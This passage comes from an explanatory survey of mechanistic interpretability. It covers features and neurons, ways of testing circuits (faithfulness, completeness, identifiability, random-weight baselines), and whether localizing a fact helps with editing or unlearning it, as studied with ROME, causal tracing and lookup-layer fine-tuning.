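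The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. People grouped features by hand to make the "Texas" node in the Dallas graph, so the units in a published diagram depend partly on human judgement, even though training produced the features.

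### Explaining where heads attend

Freezing the attention patterns leaves the most interesting part of induction unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods could explain this, so their graph is in a sense a step backward.

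Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. If autoencoders split the streams at the query and key positions into features, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K v_j) + terms for errors and constants

Here a_i and b_j are the strengths of features at the query and key positions. The largest terms show which pairs of features contributed most to the head's attention. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge. To keep the calculation manageable, they used autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so influence through MLP blocks was no longer linear.

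In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They also found heads that had earlier marked "Sally" as following "Aunt", as a previous-token head would. But these heads attended to "Aunt" because "Sally" is a first name and "Aunt" is a title that comes before a name, though the analysis left out any effect of position.

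Olsson and colleagues suggested in 2022 that induction heads in large models might match on meaning, but they could not trace this matching. This example supports their suggestion, although it comes from one prompt. The method explains a head's score at each position but does not automatically show why one position received the most attention after the softmax.

### The case for native neurons

All of this work assumes that a model's own neurons are poor units. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged that assumption in October 2026. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the early evidence for superposition was misdiagnosed. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay argues that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination,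 so the network was not storing it there. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata also thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

Cammarata thinks the late layers of InceptionV1 are confusing because of design faults that later architectures fixed, and that weak tools made the confusion worse. Cammarata retrained the network with such fixes, at the same size and on the same data, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. The superposition hypothesis suggests that smaller networks should instead mix more unrelated things.

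On this account, most of the remaining oddities come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands during training. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Its triggers look arbitrary to anyone who sees the neuron only after training.

For language models, the essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take large positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one function. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

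Goodfire's companion paper replaces some of these judgements with measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. They tested three properties:

- Sparsity: setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.
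- Number of roles: they traced what drives each neuron and what later parts do with its output, and grouped the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the rest.
- Predictability: AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When descriptions were used to simulate strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

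The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a description that captures only the general topic can separate the passages that activate a neuron most strongly from random text. The simulation is a better test, since a description scores well only if it predicts the activity that the model depends on. The simulation covers only strong activations, but the sparsity result suggests that the model depends mostly on these. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

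### Replies to Goodfire

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply that tested whether the sparsity result holds in other models, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6. Goodfire reported that its rule keeps about 8% of the active neurons, but that figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the share is about 18%.

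These results limit what we can conclude from sparsity. A large model may leave most of its neurons unused on each token and still use too many for anyone to inspect. The results also don't test whether each neuron has only one function, and inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned study of the 90% figure.

Other researchers reached conclusions closer to Goodfire's. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing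 many neurons, so facts are generally not stored in one place, even when the neurons are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some critics doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody knows whether its techniques apply to models from leading laboratories, whose architectures are secret.

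Goodfire's results also conflict less with the earlier comparisons than they seem to. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of a vector, including coordinates of the residual stream, while Goodfire uses it for the hidden units of MLP blocks. The figure of 1,500 neurons against 100 features is therefore weak evidence about Goodfire's units. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of MLP neurons can be both small and faithful. Ameisen and colleagues tested MLP neurons, keeping only strong activations, and found that transcoder features scored substantially better on their measures of interpretability and reconstruction. This is still evidence against neurons, though it comes from different models and older automatic descriptions.

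A model with clean neurons can still have superposition elsewhere. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so their output directions must overlap. If most of these neurons represent distinct concepts, the stream carries many more concepts than it has dimensions. Goodfire's evidence bears on the narrower question of whether superposition explains mixed neurons. Attention heads contain no MLP neurons, so a diagram of an induction circuit still needs heads or learned features to explain what the circuit is matching.

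### Training models to have smaller circuits

Researchers can also change the model instead of the units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of a set of simple Python tasks, they then removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar loss. In the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, one neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the string.

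At a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The method therefore produces models that are easy to study but much weaker than the models people use.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an existing model, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for one chosen behaviour. Each round, the procedure ranks the edges with a version of EAP-IG and cuts up to 30% of them. It then trains the adapter so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original's. A cut stands only if accuracy falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise the procedure restores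 the edges and tries a smaller cut.

Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. The condensed circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges, and in 30 of the 32 combinations they were smaller than the circuits that EAP-IG found in the unchanged model:

| Behaviour | Average reduction in edges |
|---|---|
| Repeated-token induction | 18.2 times |
| Indirect object | 17.7 times |
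| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1 times |
| Python documentation | 2.7 times |

Running the same search without training the adapter gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average, so most of the reduction in circuit size came from changing the model. The behaviour depended almost entirely on the induction circuits. Cutting their edges lowered median accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.96.

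Small circuits can be checked exhaustively, which is impossible for large ones. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and a computer can test them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller subset that worked. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. A circuit of similar accuracy in the unchanged model needed 61 heads, 36 of which had no known role.

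Condensation raised perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text by a median of 9%, more than the limit applied during the procedure. The resulting circuit also describes the adapted model, which gave the same answer as the original a median of 96.5% of the time but may use a different mechanism. The circuit has fewer parts, but they are still whole heads and MLP blocks, so each is no easier to interpret. When Senthil Kumar condensed the circuit for one behaviour, the circuits for the other three stayed the same size.

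## How a proposed circuit is tested

Researchers test whether a circuit can do the task alone, whether the model needs it, whether it leaves anything out, and whether the same parts turn up for every input and only for this task. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Five tests on one small model

A model with two internal parts is enough to show how most of the tests differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, uses such a model. The model's input X is 0 or 1, parts A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either part could produce it alone. In this example, ablating a part means setting it to 0.

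Let F(M) be the full model's score on a behaviour, and F(C) its score when everything outside circuit C is ablated. For a set of parts K, M∖K is the model with K ablated, and C∖K is the circuit with K also ablated.

- Sufficiency: the circuit performs the task alone. The circuit {A} is sufficient.
- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M), or the two sets of output probabilities are close. Suppose that a model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 40%, and a circuit gives them 99% and 1%. The circuit picks the right name, so it is sufficient, but its KL divergence from the model is about 1.18 nats, so it is not faithful.
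- Necessity: the model fails without the circuit, so F(M∖C) is low. The circuit {A} is faithful but not necessary, because B still gives the right output.
- Completeness: the circuit responds to damage as the model does, so F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K of the circuit's parts. The circuit {A} fails this test too. Without A the circuit always outputs 0, while the full model still has B.
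- Minimality: the circuit has no superfluous parts. The circuit {A, B} is faithful, necessary and complete, but it isn't the smallest faithful circuit, since either part could go.

Definitions vary between papers, most of all for minimality. Wang and colleagues, who found the indirect object circuit, required only that each part matter once some set of other parts is removed. By that standard {A, B} is minimal, because A matters when B is removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues measure minimality as the share of the model's edges that the circuit keeps.

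### The indirect object circuit's scores

The indirect object circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, which was the measure of its faithfulness. It also passed Wang and colleagues' test of minimality, since for each head they found a set of other heads whose removal made that head matter. Completeness was harder to achieve. A smaller circuit without the backup name movers came even closer to the full model's logit difference, but it failed under further ablations that the full model withstood, which is why the circuit includes the backup heads. Even the 26-head circuit did badly when the researchers searched for the ablations on which it and the model differed most.

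### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that an experimenter has to make:

- how large the parts are
- whether to ablate parts, edges or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- at which token positions to do so
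- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then measured the indirect object circuit again. Ablating edges instead of heads gave much higher scores. When they also kept to the token positions named in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. That result is awkward because this ablation best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of edges and positions. Scores were generally lower when they used resampled values instead of means, and when they ablated at every position.

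The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 67%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt (50% and 200%) gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, which gave their circuit lower scores than the second. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model disagree on many prompts.

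Miller and colleagues argue that often no single ablation is correct, and they illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a written program instead of training. The model outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One of its edges matters only because it carries position information, which is the same for every prompt. The edge looks essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but useless under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Conmy and colleagues had searched such models by resampling but scored the results against the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to search and to define the correct circuit, ACDC and two other search methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

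The choice of ablation helps define the task. If activations outside the circuit are set to zero, for instance, a circuit for identifying indirect objects must also include the components that predict a name will come next.

Experimenters also choose how many edges to leave in place when they test a circuit. They can keep only the edges that a search selected, or keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second method is common and much more lenient. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried both on the edges shared by their circuits for copying a repeated sequence. Across five Pythia models, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 with the strict method and from 0.51 to 0.99 with the lenient one. In the largest model, accuracy was 0.85 higher with the lenient method.

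### When other parts compensate

If ablating a head barely changes the output, the head may do very little, or other components may be compensating for its loss, as the backup name movers do in the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced these backups, but in 2023 McGrath and colleagues saw similar compensation in models trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Later researchers often call it self-repair.

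Comparing a head's direct contribution to the logit difference with the effect of removing it helps to distinguish a head that does little from one whose removal is compensated for by later components. Suppose that a head's own output adds 2.0 to the logit difference, but removing the head lowers the total by only 0.3. Later components must have made up the other 1.7. If the head did little, both measurements would be low. Some of the compensation may come from layer normalisation rather than backup heads, because layer normalisation automatically scales up whatever remains when a large output disappears.

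*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the Hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the result. In the small model, A and B both work all the time, whereas a backup head may change what it does only after the main head is removed. In both cases, an experimenter has to remove the suspected substitutes together to see what they do.

### Whether circuits recur across inputs and differ between tasks

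The five tests don't measure whether a circuit holds across a task's examples or is particular to that task, so Li and Subramani add two more. A circuit is consistent if most of the same parts recur from one example of the task to another, and specific if ablating it hurts its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would. If every task needs a model's first MLP block, a circuit consisting of that block is consistent and necessary for addition but not specific to it. Conversely, if a model uses different neurons for each pair of numbers, the neurons for 47 + 63 may be specific to addition but not consistent, because few of them recur in other sums.

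The study covered six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. The study found circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that distributes credit for the model's output one layer at a time.

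For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores as that example's circuit. Units that appeared in at least half of these formed the task's circuit. Three measures followed:

reuse = average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without random units − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits

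The random units matched the circuit in number and type, because removing any large set of parts does some harm. Li and Subramani did all of this twice for each method, once with heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with single MLP neurons:

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
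| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced activations with means instead of zeros.

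The make-up of the larger circuits explains much of this. A circuit with a tenth of Gemma-2-2B's 234 components has about 24, and in those found with EAP-IG, an average of at least 20 were MLP blocks, out of 26 in the whole model. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would probably ruin almost any task. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG's circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects could even be identical. The result is therefore strong evidence that circuits of this size and kind are not specific, but weaker evidence that no set of whole components could be. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, the circuit for addition was specific in most models. They also split pairs of circuits into shared and unshared parts. Removing the parts found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For every other task, removing the shared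 parts did the most damage.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head was an attention sink, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task, such as digits or names. Li and Subramani point out that this overlap need not be a fault in the method, because a model may reuse general-purpose components across tasks. The overlap still complicates any attempt to change one behaviour by editing its circuit.

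Some circuits passed one test and failed another. The component circuits for Boolean logic recurred reliably but were barely necessary, partly because some models were already close to guessing on that task. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy unchanged. An experiment with learned features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts did not hurt performance, but removing each prompt's own top features cut the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. The recurring features seem to represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. In general, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and somewhat more consistent, and they used a tenth as many units.

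The two discovery methods also produced different circuits. For one task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of only 0.23, measured as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts in the two circuits together. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

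All five models had at most 4 billion parameters, and every task had a short answer. Larger models might contain circuits that are both consistent and specific. Nobody has shown whether the trade-off holds for long, open-ended answers.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Low overlap would matter less if circuits with different parts performed the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with their repeated ACDC searches on the copying task, where the rule is the same for rare and common tokens. They used four groups of prompts sorted by token frequency and one mixed group, and ran the search three times per group on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

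Circuits from the same group had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, and circuits from different groups overlapped slightly but reliably less. Someone who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms for rare and common tokens.

To test whether the edges found for only one group were specialized for it, the researchers added them to the edges common to all five groups. Edges specialized for rare tokens, for example, should help on rare tokens and do little elsewhere. The added edges raised accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one group to a prompt in another. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the output followed the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same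 when both prompts came from the same group. The researchers call the mismatch "phantom specialization".

The stable part of these circuits looks like the familiar induction circuit. Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the common edges, and in the largest model all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern appeared in those edges. The edges that varied came disproportionately from heads that attend to the start token or spread their attention widely.

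These checks could have missed a real difference, so the researchers built a task that has one. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The same checks can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models made for the purpose. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found circuits that looked different but worked on each other's inputs.

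The overlap of 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP therefore does not prove that a model solves a task in two ways, or that one method is wrong. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the two circuits do the same thing. Phantom specialization does not account for low specificity either, because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs within a task, while Li and Subramani compared different tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing circuits run at least three searches per condition, keep the edges that most searches find, and test each circuit on every condition.

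### Explanations that the evidence cannot single out

This variation stems from the problem of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer about the model, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest average error.

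The model with parts A and B fails this condition under the usual test of faithfulness, because the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output without error. Requiring the smallest circuit still leaves both {A} and {B}. Since A and B are interchangeable, no general preference for simplicity gives a reason to pick one over the other. A circuit can therefore be faithful and minimal without being identifiable.

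Further interventions show which circuit is correct. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the full model output 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0, and forcing B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way. Only {A, B} predicts every output correctly, although a rule of minimality would have rejected it. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions would distinguish the candidate circuits, especially if different routes operate on different inputs.

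In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) showed how common such rivals can be. They trained networks on Boolean functions, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network, and the numbers grew steeply with network size. Bayat Makou and colleagues see their own results as evidence that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

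*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network may run one particular algorithm, but points out that identifying it requires evidence that rules out the alternatives. When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the small model, that would mean saying that either part is enough.

### Plausible findings in untrained networks

The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software reported brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number. Interpretability methods can fail in a similar way. Other researchers have obtained plausible saliency maps, learned features and circuits from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

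The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the model. If B copies are tested, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random copies match the trained model, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, when none match.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early Google language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. A random network still passes on much of the information in its input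 words, so a probe can find a property that the model never computed.

These experiments concern probes, and the paper relies on other studies for its claims about circuits. The closest equivalent for circuits is *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Claudia Shi and colleagues, 2024), which proposed statistical tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency.

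The position paper also recommends that researchers report how much error their best explanation leaves and how much the result changes with new data or settings. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. Much of this testing takes little compute even for large models, because an experimenter can randomise a single block or rotate the activations at one layer without training anything. But comparison with random networks can't single out one explanation. In the model with two parts, {A} and {B} would both do better than a random network, so the test would give no reason to prefer either.

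## Whether locating a behaviour helps to change it

A circuit that passes its tests describes how a model produces a behaviour. Many researchers hope that it also shows where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues build their survey on this hope. The argument has five premises:

1. The behaviour runs through a small part of the model.
2. Circuit discovery finds that part.
3. Changing that part changes the behaviour, and the change lasts.
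4. The change leaves other behaviours alone.
5. The result is better than what people can get without a circuit.

The last premise is easy to overlook, but the other four could all be true even if ordinary fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) worked just as well with less effort.

Weight changes are a good test because they last beyond a single run. In what Zhang and colleagues call targeted optimization, an engineer trains a chosen set of weights w and freezes all the others:

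w ← w − η ∇_w L

Here L is the loss on examples of the wanted behaviour, and η is the size of each step. The circuit is used only to choose w, so a fair test compares that choice with other sets of the same size, including random ones.

### Tracing facts to the middle layers

The best-known test concerns facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt:

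1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save its internal values.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal value from the clean run. Record how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring the stream just before the prediction also helped, as expected, since the answer has to be there by then.

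Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers detect the subject and add stored information about it to the residual stream. Attention heads in later layers then carry this information to the end of the prompt.

### Rewriting a fact with one update

To test this account, they tried to change a fact by editing a single MLP block with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the block's second matrix W as a lookup table. The neuron activations k at the end of "Space Needle" are the key, and the block's output Wk is the value stored under it. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME needs a key k* and a new value v*.

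For the key, ROME averages the neuron activations for "Space Needle" over a set of short random openings. It finds the value by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" without much changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". It then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C records how keys vary over a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives Ŵk* = v*, so the table now returns the new value for the Space Needle. For any other key k, the output changes by

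(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction measures the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the other subject keeps its old value exactly. If it is 0.3, that subject receives 30% of the change. This is a reason to expect that most other facts will survive. The facts at risk are those about subjects with similar keys.

On 10,000 records from a standard question set, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did so nearly as often, at 99.6%. Meng and colleagues found a clearer advantage for ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of false statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects alone, while each rival method did badly at one or the other.

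### Edits that succeed in the wrong place

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit from tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether tracing also works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. ROME and its successor MEMIT edit this model within layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

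If tracing shows where to edit, then an edit should work best in layers where the fact has a large tracing effect. Hase and colleagues edited each fact at nine different layers and scored the result:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. They also measured how much of the variance in the score each factor could explain:

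| Factors used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures make tracing look worse than they should, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation among the successful edits for tracing to explain. But the finding also held in conditions without this problem. Hase and colleagues added three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, although much of the variance remained unexplained. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses, a task with little practical value. The result also held in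 GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, and when edits were scored on paraphrases and similar subjects.

### How both findings can be true

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit can override a fact without changing the layers that supply it. If layers 5 to 9 each add one unit in favour of "Seattle", an edit to layer 15 that adds ten units in favour of "Paris" will outweigh them, even though layer 15 held nothing about the Space Needle. Tracing would correctly locate the fact in layers 5 to 9, and the edit would still work. Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so.

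Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any MLP block in the middle layers could store any fact, so their theory did not require each fact to have its own best layer. They relied on earlier evidence that swapping transformer layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite other work in which rearranging the layers badly damaged a model, so they find their own explanation surprising and leave open whether it is correct.

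Tracing was still useful at a coarser level, because it drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better at that token than at others. But it did not help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. The experiments covered only short English statements, two models and edits to whole layers, so they do not show that every kind of localization is useless.

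Researchers often try to confirm that they have located a behaviour by editing the place they found and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If an edit somewhere else would have worked equally well, the change doesn't confirm the location.

A better check would use a model in which the location of the stored knowledge is already known. *LACUNA* (2026) provides one by fixing which weights will store certain knowledge before the model sees the data. Without such a reference, researchers can only compare localization methods with each other, which shows whether the methods agree but not whether they are correct. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that the success of unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) does not causally depend on targeting the weights that localization methods select.

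### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to Hase and colleagues in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree about causal tracing but attribute the problem to the kind of localization used. Causal tracing, ACDC and edge attribution patching all rank parts of a model by their effect on the output, which Guo and colleagues call output tracing. They argue that this favours the wrong stage of factual recall.

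When a model reads an athlete's name, MLP blocks first add the athlete's sport to the residual stream (the lookup stage). Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer in the format the prompt calls for. Damaging the extraction components can stop the model from answering one kind of question, but the fact remains in the stream, and the model can still use it to answer another kind. Editing the lookup stage should keep the fact out of the stream.

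Guo and colleagues tested this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 1,567 athletes in three sports. They reassigned 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport from each layer and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose steeply. For facts from CounterFact, where answers don't fall into a few categories, they used path patching to find first the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLP blocks that feed those components.

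The edit itself was fine-tuning restricted to the chosen weights, with the same number of weights for lookup, output tracing and a random choice. The loss also rewarded the model for keeping its other facts and for predicting ordinary text. Three checks went beyond the original wording of the question:

- In a multiple-choice format, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer far more often, beating the other localization methods by more than 40%.
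- The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
- After edits guided by output tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy. Edits to the lookup layers left much less of it.

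Guo and colleagues found that training the lookup layers worked better than training all the MLP blocks or a random selection of them, so the usual shortcut of training only MLP blocks does not explain the advantage. Edits guided by output tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which is consistent with what Hase and colleagues had found.

The evidence that these edits survive retraining comes from only one task. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing for any method. When the researchers edited the model to say that every athlete in one sport played golf, the methods did about equally well on most measures. The retraining test was uninformative there, because a model that relearns the sport of half the players can guess that the rest play it too.

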